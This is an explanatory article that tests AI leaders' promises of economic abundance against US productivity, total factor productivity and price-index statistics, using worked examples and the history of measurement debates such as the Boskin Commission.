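# AI and the promise of abundance: what productivity statistics measure and what they show

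## What AI advocates promised and what would count as abundance

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. Several of the people who build these systems predict that AI will make societies so productive that goods and services become cheap and plentiful for everyone. They usually call this abundance, a state in which most people can get most of the goods and services they want for little money or work. Economists have no single statistic for abundance, but they can check the prediction piece by piece using long-running measures of how much a country produces, how many hours its people work, what things cost and who receives the income.

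### What the advocates said, and when

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the economic case for abundance in an essay called "Moore's Law for Everything", which he posted on 16 March 2021, according to ForkLog. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years while the price of computing halves. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing becoming "half as expensive every two years" for decades. He argued that cheap labour would make this possible, because wages are a large cost at many stages of production. A house that robots built from materials mined on the site would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would be lower still if other robots had built them.

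Altman said openly that the price of labour "will fall towards zero", which is a problem because most people live by selling labour. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* describes his remedy, a national fund that would each year take 2.5 percent of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of all land, in dollars, and pay the proceeds to every adult. The payments would depend on tax law at least as much as on technology. Altman estimated that within ten years, 250 million American adults would each get $13,500 a year. That comes to about $3.4 trillion a year, so the companies and land would have to be worth about $135 trillion in total. He assumed that both would roughly double in value over the decade.

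In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guessed that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He was less confident about economic growth and inequality, because human institutions constrain an economy in ways that more intelligence may not fix. His "dream scenario" for poor countries was growth of 20 percent a year, a line that *AI for Less Suffering* quotes. He had no firm answer to how people would earn a living once AI did nearly everything better and more cheaply, but he suggested possibilities, including a large basic income.

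In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the price of a given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he argued that intelligence and energy have always been the limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both "(and good governance)", people could "theoretically have anything else". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear along the way. Fortune (2025) reported that by July he thought the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter".

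The entrepreneur Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left its board, has made the most extravagant claims. Outside the White House on 29 September 2026, he said that the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income rather than a basic one. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, quotes him promising "everyone in the world" better medical care than he gets. A reporter replied, "Not if they haven't got a job." In early November, Musk repeated his view that abundance could make retirement savings unnecessary, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) found seven financial and technology experts who advised people to keep saving. A week later, his forecast also included castles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate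 Scarcity* (2026).

OpenAI's tone in 2026 was more sober. In a June statement, the company compared AI to electricity in the 1920s and said it did not want a future in which everything was automated (Amir, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman lays out his company's vision*). In an interview released on 26 July and summarised in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), Altman said that the four-hour working week had never arrived and that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans. On 23 August he admitted that he had been wrong in 2023 to expect the newly released GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly. He had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, himself included. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports that he has access to OpenAI's Codex agent but still opens emails, copies, pastes and keeps a to-do list as he did twenty years ago.

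Since a promise that has not fallen due cannot have failed, the dates matter.

| Statement | Expected by the end of 2026 | Expected later, or undated |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, "Moore's Law for Everything", March 2021 | Programs that read legal documents and give medical advice (within five years) | Assembly-line work by machines (within ten years); $13,500 per adult (about 2031); halving prices (no starting date) |
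| Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024 | Possibly powerful AI, which "could come as early as 2026" or take much longer | The medical and economic gains, five to ten years after powerful AI |
| Altman, "Three Observations", February 2025 | A tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI | Perhaps everyone able to accomplish more than today's most influential person (about 2035) |
| Altman, "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025 | Agents that do cognitive work (2025); systems that reach novel insights (2026) | Robots working in the physical world (perhaps 2027); abundant intelligence and energy (2030s) |
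| Musk, autumn 2026 | Nothing | Universal high income, superb medical care, castles (no date) |

Everything in the middle column concerns what AI can do or what AI itself costs. All of it could be true without anyone's rent having gone down. None of these statements promised general abundance by December 2026, so its absence would not refute them. Altman's 2023 expectation about the software industry, however, was wrong about speed by his own account. The fair question in 2026 is whether the steps that must come before abundance are under way.

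### Four things the word can mean

Abundance can mean that a country produces more per person or that particular goods get cheaper. People also use the word for wide access to necessities such as housing, food, medical care and schooling, and for freedom from having to work. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes thought his contemporaries' grandchildren would nearly attain that freedom.

Advocates shift between different meanings of abundance. Amodei's 20 percent figure is about output, Altman's claim of a halving is about prices, and Musk's claim about medical care is about access. Musk's claim that savings will be pointless and a high income universal suggests freedom from work, yet Hilotin's *Elon Musk* reports that he argued at the same White House event that AI will increase the demand for human labour.

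An invented island shows how much the meanings of abundance can differ. Its 100 inhabitants all work 40 hours a week. Ninety of them earn $30,000 a year and spend it all on necessities. A full set of necessities costs $40,000, so they go without a dentist and share crowded houses. The other ten own the island's businesses and earn $130,000 each. They buy the full set and spend the remaining $90,000 on cruises that cost $10,000 each. The island's total output is $4 million a year, or $40,000 per person.

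Now the cruise company adopts software that lets the same crew, in the same hours, run 190 cruises a year instead of 90. The extra $1 million goes to the ten owners, who spend it on the extra cruises, so the price stays at $10,000. Output per person has risen by 25 percent, to $50,000, and a statistician would be right to report that growth. But no price has fallen, ninety people are still $10,000 short of a full set of necessities, and everybody still works 40 hours, so most of the islanders would not recognize the growth in their own lives.

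Goods can get cheaper without improving people's access to necessities. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an AI enthusiast, argued that technology pushes down the prices of televisions and software every year, while the prices of education, health care and housing soar. He blamed regulation for keeping technology out of those three sectors (Fortune, 2023).

### Measuring output and growth

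The standard measure of a country's output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services produced there in a given period. "Final" means statisticians count a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it, since the price of the loaf already includes the flour. GDP includes the groceries for a home-cooked meal but not the work of cooking it.

Nominal GDP is measured in current prices, so it rises when prices rise, even if nobody produces more. To remove that effect, statisticians divide it by a price index, which tracks the cost of a collection of goods and services relative to a base year set at 100. An index used this way is called a deflator, and the result is real GDP. Suppose nominal GDP rises from $1,000 billion to $1,050 billion while the index rises from 100 to 103. Real GDP is 1,050 ÷ 1.03, or about $1,019 billion, so the economy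 has grown by 1.9 percent rather than 5 percent.

Some of that growth may come from more work. Hours worked is everyone's total over the period, so it rises when more people take jobs or when each person works longer. If hours in the example rose by 1 percent, real output per hour rose by only about 0.9 percent. Economists can also separate out the contribution of machines and buildings, and they call the remainder total factor productivity.

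A growth rate is the percentage change from one period to another. News reports often annualise quarterly growth, which means they give the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. Growth of 1 percent in a quarter becomes 1.01⁴ − 1, or 4.1 percent, annualised. Annualising also magnifies temporary effects, such as a warm winter or a big shipment that arrives in March instead of April, so one strong quarter is poor evidence of a lasting change.

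Small differences in yearly growth become very large ones over a working life, because each year's growth builds on the last. An income that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years is multiplied by (1 + *g*)ⁿ. Starting from $50,000, in constant prices:

| Yearly growth | Income after 35 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $70,800 | 70 years |
| 2 percent | $100,000 | 35 years |
| 3 percent | $140,700 | 23 years |

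An extra percentage point of growth a year for a generation would be an excellent result for any technology, but it would fall far short of what the advocates describe. If the price of everything a household buys halved every two years while its money income stayed the same, its real income would grow by 41 percent a year. Amodei's dream scenario is slower but still extraordinary. He puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. At 20 percent annual growth per person, the region would reach the present American level in 20 years, compared with more than 120 years at 3 percent.

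### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for abundance runs like this:

1. AI speeds up tasks.
2. The savings add up to national gains.
3. The gains reach most people.
4. The gains reach the things people lack.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and each can be false even if the ones before it are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the conclusion about a 41 percent chance.

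The claim that AI speeds up tasks is the easiest of these to test. An experiment would support it if workers randomly assigned to use AI did equally good work in less time than those without it. It would count against the claim if the time saved in drafting went back into checking and repair. Altman has said that he hears of scientists who are two or three times more productive and programmers who are ten times more productive. These testimonials may well be accurate for people's most productive hours, but they don't show whether the gains hold over a month of ordinary work.

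Real output per hour for the whole economy shows whether the savings add up. Growth in this measure would support the claim that they do if it were clearly faster than before AI spread, lasted for years, and was strongest in the industries that use AI most. Flat figures long after most firms had rebuilt their work around AI would be strong evidence against the claim. Flat figures early on are weaker evidence because, as Altman admits, inertia might delay the gains. But optimists could cite inertia indefinitely, so their forecast needs a date by which they would give it up.

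If the gains reach most people, the median worker's pay, including benefits and adjusted for consumer prices, should rise about as fast as output per hour, or public payments should make up the difference. A sign that the gains are not reaching most people would be the pattern on the island, where output climbs while workers' share of income falls and median pay stands still. The advocates themselves do not expect markets to spread the gains. Altman said in March 2026 that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it (Lichtenberg, 2026). The next month, OpenAI in effect asked governments to make the third premise true. Its 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", proposed reform on a scale it compared to the New Deal, including tax changes, a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI's growth,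 and a four-day week without a pay cut (Fortune, 2026).

*Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*, Karpf's reply to the 2021 essay, was an early objection to the last premise, about the things people lack. Karpf argues that labour is not what makes housing, health care or higher education expensive in America. He attributes the high price of city homes to zoning rules, short-term lets and wealthy buyers who treat property as an investment, none of which a robot bricklayer would change. If he is right, AI could make building nearly free without lowering rents.

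The hours of work needed to buy necessities would show whether AI has brought abundance, but even the record before AI is open to dispute. Fortune (2026) cites an index in which the cost of essentials rose by 3.2 percent a year over about two decades, against 2.5 percent for consumer prices in general; housing went from 23 to 29 percent of the average renter's spending between 2001 and 2024. *Rethinking the Cost of Living with Mark Perry's "Chart of the Century"*, published by Human Progress, a group that campaigns for a more hopeful view of economic progress, divides prices by wages instead. On that measure, the average basket took 16.7 percent less working time to buy in December 2025 than in January 2000, and only five of 14 items took more.

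The two accounts are closer than they look. Hourly wages rose by 131 percent over the 26 years that Human Progress covers, and a price that climbs 3.2 percent a year for that long rises by 127 percent. The periods do not match exactly, but this rough comparison suggests that an average earner had to work about as many hours to buy essentials in 2025 as in 2000. A renter on below-average pay may well have had to work more. To bring abundance, AI would have to cause a sustained fall in the hours people must work to pay for rent, a doctor's visit or a degree.

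## Output per hour and total factor productivity

Real output per hour, or labour productivity, is the standard test of whether time saved on particular tasks adds up to national gains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes it every quarter and estimates once a year how much of its growth came from more capital and a more skilled workforce. The rest is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the closest official measure of whether a country is getting more out of the same resources.

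### How the BLS counts output and hours

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates output per hour by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. According to the August edition of its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the agency measures output by subtracting from GDP what government, nonprofit institutions and households produce, and it also excludes the hours people work there. The household part includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which statisticians count in GDP although nobody works to produce it. The remainder, called business output, was about 77 percent of GDP in 2025. The headline figure also excludes farms, which lowers the share to 76 percent.

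Governments do not sell services such as policing, so national accountants value them mostly by what they cost, and most of that cost is wages. Output per hour calculated this way would hardly change however well or badly police officers did their jobs, so it is sensible to leave government output out of the headline figure. But this means that if AI helped state schools teach better, or nonprofit hospitals treat more patients with the same staff, the headline figure would not rise, even though schooling and medical care are among the things people most want to be cheaper.

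Hours are harder to count than one might expect. The main source is a monthly survey of employers, which asks how many hours they paid for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that productivity depends on hours worked, and that the survey tells employers to report a standard working week for salaried staff. The agency therefore removes paid leave, using a second survey of employers, and adds unpaid overtime, using a survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expresses the correction as a ratio:

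hours worked ÷ hours paid = (paid hours worked + unpaid overtime) ÷ (paid hours worked + paid leave)

An employee who is paid for 2,080 hours a year, takes 160 of them as leave and works 80 unpaid hours in the evenings has worked 2,000 hours. Her ratio of hours worked to hours paid is 0.96. The household survey also supplies the hours of farm workers, the self-employed and unpaid workers in family businesses.

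### Growth accounting

A worker with a digger moves more earth in an hour than a worker with a shovel, but someone had to give up other things to pay for the digger. Output per hour also rises if somebody finds a better way to use the shovel, without any new machinery. The difference matters for abundance because goods that take less labour but much more machinery to make have not necessarily become cheap.

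The economist Robert Solow set out the standard way of separating the two in a 1957 paper, "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function". A production function is a formula for the most output that given inputs can yield. Suppose that output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and a multiplier *A*, which stands for everything else:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

If capital alone grows by 1 percent, output grows by a smaller percentage, which economists call the elasticity of output with respect to capital. Labour has an elasticity too. Over a short period, output growth equals the growth of *A*, plus the growth of each input multiplied by its elasticity.

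Nobody can observe these elasticities directly, but under certain conditions prices reveal them. Capital's elasticity is the extra output from one more unit of capital, times the amount of capital, divided by total output. In a competitive market, a firm keeps adding capital until the output from one more unit is worth exactly what that unit costs to rent. Put the rent in place of the extra output, and the elasticity becomes the total rent divided by the value of output, which is capital's share of costs. The same reasoning gives labour's share. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, the two shares add up to one. With α for capital's share:

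growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

Statisticians can measure everything in this equation except the last term, so they find it by subtraction. Economists often call it the Solow residual for that reason.

Labour in the equation means more than hours. The BLS sorts workers by age, education and sex and weights each group by its share of total wages, so an hour of an experienced engineer's time counts for more than an hour of a trainee's. Growth of labour is therefore growth of hours plus growth of "labour composition", the shift towards workers who earn more. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the version that matters for productivity:

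growth of output per hour = α × growth of capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth of labour composition + growth of TFP

Solow applied his method to American data for 1909 to 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled. More capital explained only an eighth of the increase. He attributed the other seven-eighths to "technical change", a term he used for any shift in the production function, including the effect of a better-educated workforce. A year before Solow's paper, the economist Moses Abramovitz had called a similar remainder a "measure of our ignorance".

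TFP's contribution is smaller in recent data than in Solow's result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, with TFP accounting for 0.9 percentage points. Some of the difference from Solow's result comes from changes in accounting, since the BLS now counts education under labour composition and treats software and research as capital. It also weights each of 90 types of asset by an estimated rental price, so a dollar's worth of servers, which wear out in a few years, counts for more each year than a dollar's worth of warehouse.

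The remainder combines several effects. The BLS lists technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the reallocation of resources and "other factors". Returns to scale raise TFP when a growing delivery company fills its vans and so needs fewer of them per parcel. Reallocation raises it when shoppers leave a badly run chain for a well-run one, even if neither chain changes how it works. The remainder also includes measurement errors, such as any failure of price indexes to account for changes in quality.

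Measured TFP also reflects failures of the assumptions behind it. The BLS sets total costs equal to the value of output less certain taxes, so it counts profits as a cost of capital even if they come from a lack of competition. If some profits do, the weight on capital is too high, and because capital usually grows faster than labour, measured TFP growth is usually too low.

### The figures for 2025

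In 2025 the output of private nonfarm businesses grew by 2.6 percent and hours by 0.4 percent, so output per hour grew by 2.2 percent. Capital grew by 2.7 percent, or 2.3 percent per hour worked, which contributed 0.9 percentage points to that growth. Labour composition contributed 0.4 points and TFP 0.8. The three add up to 2.1 instead of 2.2 because the BLS rounds each figure separately.

If capital per hour grew by 2.3 percent and contributed 0.9 points, the weight on capital, α, was 0.9 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.39. Because these figures are rounded, α could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.42. Capital grew by 2.7 percent and labour, including composition, by 1.1 percent. With α at 0.39, combined inputs therefore grew by 0.39 × 2.7 + 0.61 × 1.1, or 1.7 percent, which matches the BLS figure.

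Given that weight, investment alone raises output per hour slowly. To add one percentage point to the annual growth of output per hour, capital per hour would have to grow about 2.6 percentage points faster, at nearly 5 percent a year. Among the periods below, it grew fastest in 2000–07, at 3.4 percent a year.

| Private nonfarm business, percent a year | Output per hour | From capital per hour | From labour composition | TFP |
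|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Output per hour grew 0.7 percentage points faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19, and TFP accounted for more than half of the increase. The 2019–25 pace matched that of the 1990s but was slower than that of 2000–07. TFP also accounted for most of the slowdown from 2024 to 2025, growing about half as fast in 2025 as it had the year before. It grew 0.8 percent in 2025, slightly below its average since 1987. The table doesn't show whether AI affected any of these figures, but everything in it is within the normal range for the United States.

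The kind of capital has changed more than the amount. In the 1990s, computers and other information-processing equipment added 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, while software, research and other intellectual property added about 0.3. In 2024, the equipment added 0.1 and the intellectual property 0.7. The BLS has no such breakdown for 2025 yet, because it bases its first estimate of capital on six broad asset classes.

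The 2025 row dates from March 2026 and is preliminary. On 20 November 2026 the BLS published figures for separate industries, and Targeted News Service reported that TFP had risen in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade. The previous year's release, the BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), showed increases in 13 of 21. The national figure of 0.8 percent may also have changed with the November data. An earlier edition of the BLS's *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs in the private nonfarm business* put 2024 growth at 1.3 percent for TFP and 2.7 percent for output per hour, which were later revised to 1.5 and 3.0 percent.

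### Why short-run readings mislead

TFP growth reflects more than technological progress. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis hosts, shows that US TFP grew 3.9 percent in 2021 and fell 1.1 percent in 2022. Firms didn't lose technical knowledge in 2022, but they changed how hard they were using the resources they had.

A half-empty restaurant has the same kitchen as a full one and nearly as many staff. When customers return, output rises much more than measured inputs, so TFP rises, and it falls again when they leave. Solow adjusted for this by reducing his figure for capital in line with the unemployment rate, on the rough assumption that machines and people were idle in the same proportion. The BLS counts the services of the whole capital stock, whether or not firms are using all of it, so TFP growth in a recovery partly reflects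 firms making fuller use of the equipment and staff they already had.

Recessions also change who is working. In 2020 labour composition rose by 2.8 percent, several times its usual pace, because less skilled workers were more likely to lose their jobs. This made the average hour of work more productive without any individual worker becoming more productive. Many of those workers returned the following year, and composition fell by 0.8 percent. The BLS removes as much of this effect from TFP as it can, but the effect remains in the widely reported quarterly figures for output per hour.

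Productivity is overstated if people disappear from the records but keep working. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that benchmark data, the fuller records that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses to correct its monthly survey, may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still in the labour force. The goods they produce would then count in output, but their hours would not be counted. The March edition of the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) used new benchmark data to revise hours down in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Output stayed the same, so productivity growth for 2024 went up by 0.2 points. If some of the hours removed were actually worked, part of that increase is spurious.

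Ordinary revisions can be even larger. On 5 March 2026 the BLS estimated that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Nineteen days later the estimate was 1.8 percent, as FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported. The revision moved the quarter from above the average since 1947, which was then 2.2 percent, to below it. The estimate of hours had not changed, but estimated output growth had dropped from 2.6 to 1.5 percent. By August the productivity estimate was 1.6 percent.

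The BLS first estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent, then cut the estimate to 0.3 percent. Quartz (2026) attributed the cut to weaker investment and consumer spending, which had lowered GDP growth from 2.0 to 1.6 percent. In August the BLS raised its estimate of output growth by half a percentage point, and its estimate of productivity growth returned to 0.8 percent.

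These swings look larger than they are because the rates are annualised. The difference between 2.8 and 1.6 percent a year is about 0.3 percent of one quarter's output, which is a small error. Spread over six years, it would change average growth by only 0.05 points a year. That is a good reason to compare whole business cycles, as the table above mostly does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases* list growth of 3.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026, but this is a first estimate, and growth was higher a year earlier. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* shows 5.2 percent for that earlier quarter, then 1.6 and 0.8 percent for the next two.

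### A firm that replaces staff with AI

A hypothetical firm processes insurance claims. Its 100 employees each work 2,000 hours and cost $60,000 a year. It sells $10 million of services a year, and its annual costs are $6 million for staff, $2 million for outside suppliers and $2 million for capital. The firm then subscribes to an AI service, lets 20 people go, and processes as many claims as before. All prices stay the same.

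The result depends heavily on what the subscription costs:

| | Before | AI costs $0.7 million | AI costs $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Hours worked | 200,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Staff costs | $6.0 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Purchased services, including AI | $2.0 million | $2.7 million | $3.2 million |
| Capital costs | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
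| Sales per hour worked | $50.00 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| Change in TFP | – | up about 5 percent | none |

Sales per hour rise by 25 percent in both cases. In the last column, the firm replaces $1.2 million of wages with $1.2 million of software, so it uses as many resources per claim as before. With the cheaper subscription, it does the same work with $9.5 million of inputs instead of $10 million, and that saving raises TFP.

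The BLS can tell the two cases apart because its industry figures treat purchased services as a separate input. It splits the growth of an industry's output per hour into six parts: TFP, labour composition, and the contributions of capital, energy, materials and services per hour worked. For the firm with the cheaper subscription, this method would attribute a little over half of the growth to services and most of the rest about equally to TFP and capital. Capital contributes because fewer people now share the same offices and computers. In real data, output per hour in private education grew by 11.3 percent in 2024, and the BLS names purchased services as a significant contributor. If the insurance firm had bought its own servers and software instead of a subscription, the spending would have counted as investment, and more of the growth would have been attributed to capital.

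In the national total, the subscription cancels out because it is one firm's cost and another firm's income. The national figures use value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from others. At the start, the insurance firm's value added is $8 million, or $40 per hour worked. With the cheaper subscription, it falls to $7.3 million, but the AI company gains the other $0.7 million, assuming it is American and buys nothing from anyone else. If the AI company were foreign, the $0.7 million would be an import, and American output would fall by that amount.

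Suppose the AI company hires two of the 20 people and the other 18 find no work. The two firms together still produce $8 million, but in 164,000 hours, so output per hour rises from $40 to about $49, or by 22 percent. TFP rises by about 7 percent, because $7.5 million of labour and capital now produces what used to take $8 million. Yet the country has no more goods and services than before, and 18 people have lost their incomes.

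If the 18 find other jobs in which they produce $40 an hour, as they used to, total output rises to $9.4 million for the original 200,000 hours, or about $47 an hour. The country is 18 percent richer, but output per hour has risen less than it did when those 18 people were unemployed. Rising productivity therefore means greater abundance only if total output also rises, which depends on what people do with the hours AI saves.

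## Prices, quality and new products

Measures of real output, and therefore of output per hour, are only as accurate as the deflator, the price index that statisticians use to remove inflation. If spending rises by 5 percent in a year and the index rises by 3 percent, measured real output grows by about 2 percent. But if products also improve in ways the index misses, so that true inflation is only 1 percent, real output actually grows by about 4 percent. Hours worked are the same in both calculations, so output per hour also grows about two percentage points faster than the official figure.

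Optimists about AI can argue that productivity statistics understate the growth it brings, and the argument is worth testing. A chatbot subscription can cost the same all year while the model behind it improves several times, and a price index that misses the improvement will miss the growth too. Economists have already debated this question for computers and the internet.

### Matched models and hedonic prices

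Statisticians usually keep quality changes out of a price index by tracking identical items. A price collector checks the same jar of coffee in the same shop every month, and the index averages the price changes across thousands of such items. This matched-model method works well for coffee but badly for laptops, which are discontinued after a year or two. The collector then has to choose a replacement, which is usually better and may also cost more, and statisticians have to decide how much of the price difference reflects quality.

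If the old and new laptops are on sale in the same month, the difference between their prices is a reasonable estimate of what buyers think the improvement is worth. Competition should lower the old laptop's price once the new one arrives, so a matched-model index can capture some of the improvement. The index captures very little of it if manufacturers keep the old laptop's price steady until they stop selling it.

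The alternative is hedonic adjustment, which puts a price on a product's features by regression, the statistical technique of fitting a line through data. In its simplest form, the price *p* of a product in month *t* depends on its features *x*:

log *p* = *a* + *b* × *x* + *d*ₜ

Here *b* is the value buyers place on the features, and *d*ₜ is whatever the features do not explain in month *t*. The change in *d*ₜ from one month to the next is the price change at constant quality.

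Suppose that last year a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory cost $600 and one with 16 gigabytes cost $720, so doubling the memory added 20 percent to the price. This year the shop sells only a 32-gigabyte model, for $720. At last year's rate it would have cost $864, so the hedonic price has fallen by 17 percent. A price collector who replaced the 16-gigabyte laptop with the 32-gigabyte one without adjusting for memory would report no change. The hedonic method adjusts only for the features in the regression, so if the new laptop is also heavier and impossible to repair, 17 percent overstates the fall.

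Neither method can handle a product that did not exist before, because it has no earlier price. In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested that statisticians fill the gap with the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product. The fall from that price to the actual one measures what buyers gained when the product appeared. Estimating that price means guessing how people would behave at prices that were never charged, so statistical agencies generally wait until a product is common and then start following its price. The economist Jerry Hausman found that American mobile phone service began in 1983 but did not enter the consumer price index until 1998, after most of the early price falls.

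### The price of light

William Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, avoided these difficulties for one product, light. People buy candles, lamp oil and electricity to get light, which can be measured in lumens. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens. Nordhaus collected the efficiency and running cost of lighting devices from prehistory to the compact fluorescent bulb. Where records were missing, he made his own measurements, burning firewood in his fireplace and holding a light meter to an ancient Roman lamp filled with sesame oil.

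He then divided the cost of light by wages, which gives the hours of work needed to buy it. A thousand lumen-hours is roughly what an old 75-watt bulb gives off in an hour. To buy that much light, a Babylonian worker with a sesame-oil lamp had to work more than 41 hours, an American worker with tallow candles in 1800 more than five hours, and a worker in 1992 less than half a second.

Conventional price indexes missed nearly all of the fall in the price of light. They followed the prices of candles, then kerosene, then kilowatt-hours, and at each changeover they left out how much more light the new source gave for the money. Nordhaus estimated that a conventional index would have risen three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992. The actual price of a thousand lumen-hours fell from about 40 cents to about a tenth of a cent. The conventional index therefore overstated the change in price by a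 factor of between 900 and 1,600, or 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year.

Light is an extreme case, and Nordhaus chose it partly because it was so easy to measure. To extend the result, he sorted consumer spending by how completely technology had transformed each kind of product, and assumed that price indexes for the most transformed kinds had errors related to the one for light. Official figures had real wages growing about 13-fold since 1800; his adjusted estimates ranged from 40-fold to 190-fold. The higher figure is hard to believe. It implies that a worker in 1800 earned the equivalent of 16 cents an hour where a modern one earns $30, which would not have bought enough food to live on. Bread has not improved as much as light has. The study is better evidence of how wrong an index can be about one product than of the average error across products.

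### The Boskin Commission

The average error mattered politically because American pensions and tax brackets rise with the consumer price index. The Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin, to estimate the error. They reported in December 1996 that the index overstated increases in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

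| Source of the error | Example | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between kinds of goods | Beef gets dearer, so people buy chicken | 0.15 |
| Switching within a kind | Shoppers move to a cheaper variety of apple | 0.25 |
| New outlets | Shoppers move to discount stores | 0.10 |
| New products and better quality | Mobile phones, longer-lasting tyres | 0.60 |

More than half of the commission's total came from quality and new products. This part was the hardest to check, and critics concentrated on it. The commission had gone through the index category by category, relying on its members' judgement where it found no research. Brent Moulton and Karin Moses, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, replied in 1997 that the agency already made large quality adjustments whenever it replaced one item with another, and that the commission had not allowed enough for them. Others thought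 the estimate too low because it gave so little weight to entirely new goods.

Dean Baker, another critic, pointed out that if the index had been overstating inflation for decades, Americans must once have been much poorer than anyone remembers. An error of 1.1 points a year over 50 years would mean that real incomes at the start were 42 percent lower than the official series shows. This is a reason to doubt that the error had always been so big, though it does not prove that the error was small.

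The agency dealt with much of the switching problem in 1999 by changing the formula it uses to average prices within a category. Estimates of the remaining error fell less than one might expect. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd, of the Federal Reserve, put it at about 0.9 percentage points a year in 2003, and Moulton, the former critic, put it at 0.85 in 2018. Few specialists now doubt that official figures somewhat overstate inflation and understate growth.

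### Could bad price indexes explain the slowdown after 2004?

American output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.3 percent a year over the following decade, even as smartphones, search engines and social networks spread. Some economists and many technology executives suspected that the slowdown was a measurement error.

The Boskin estimate does not explain the productivity slowdown, because a constant measurement error lowers measured growth equally in both periods. Adding one point a year to both would raise growth from 2.8 to 3.8 percent before 2004 and from 1.3 to 2.3 percent after, leaving the slowdown at 1.5 points. Measurement error could account for the whole slowdown only if it were 1.5 points a year larger after 2004 than before.

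In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether worsening measurement error could explain the slowdown in American productivity growth. They replaced the official price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software with indexes from research, many of which fell faster, and recalculated growth for 1995–2004 and 2004–2014. The correction raised growth in both periods, but more in the first, so the slowdown in growth of output per hour became slightly larger.

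Errors in hardware price indexes grew but came to understate US growth by less, because the United States had stopped making much of its own hardware. In an invented example, if domestic hardware is 4 percent of output and its index overstates price growth by 6 points a year, output growth is understated by 0.24 points. If the error later rises to 8 points but domestic hardware has shrunk to 2 percent of output, the understatement is only 0.16 points. TFP changed less than output per hour in the paper's results, because correcting computer prices raises the measured capital of the firms that use computers as well as the measured output of the firms that make them.

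Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Had productivity growth continued at its earlier pace, American GDP in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion, or 17 percent, higher. He then looked for where the statistics could have missed that much output.

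Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no bigger in those that made or used more digital technology. It should have been bigger there if digital goods were the cause. Even the highest published estimate of what people gain from the internet, including free services, was less than a third of the missing output. The digital industries were also too small to account for the gap. If they make up 7 percent of GDP, for example, they would have to produce about 3.4 times as much as the statistics report to make up a shortfall of 17 percent of GDP.

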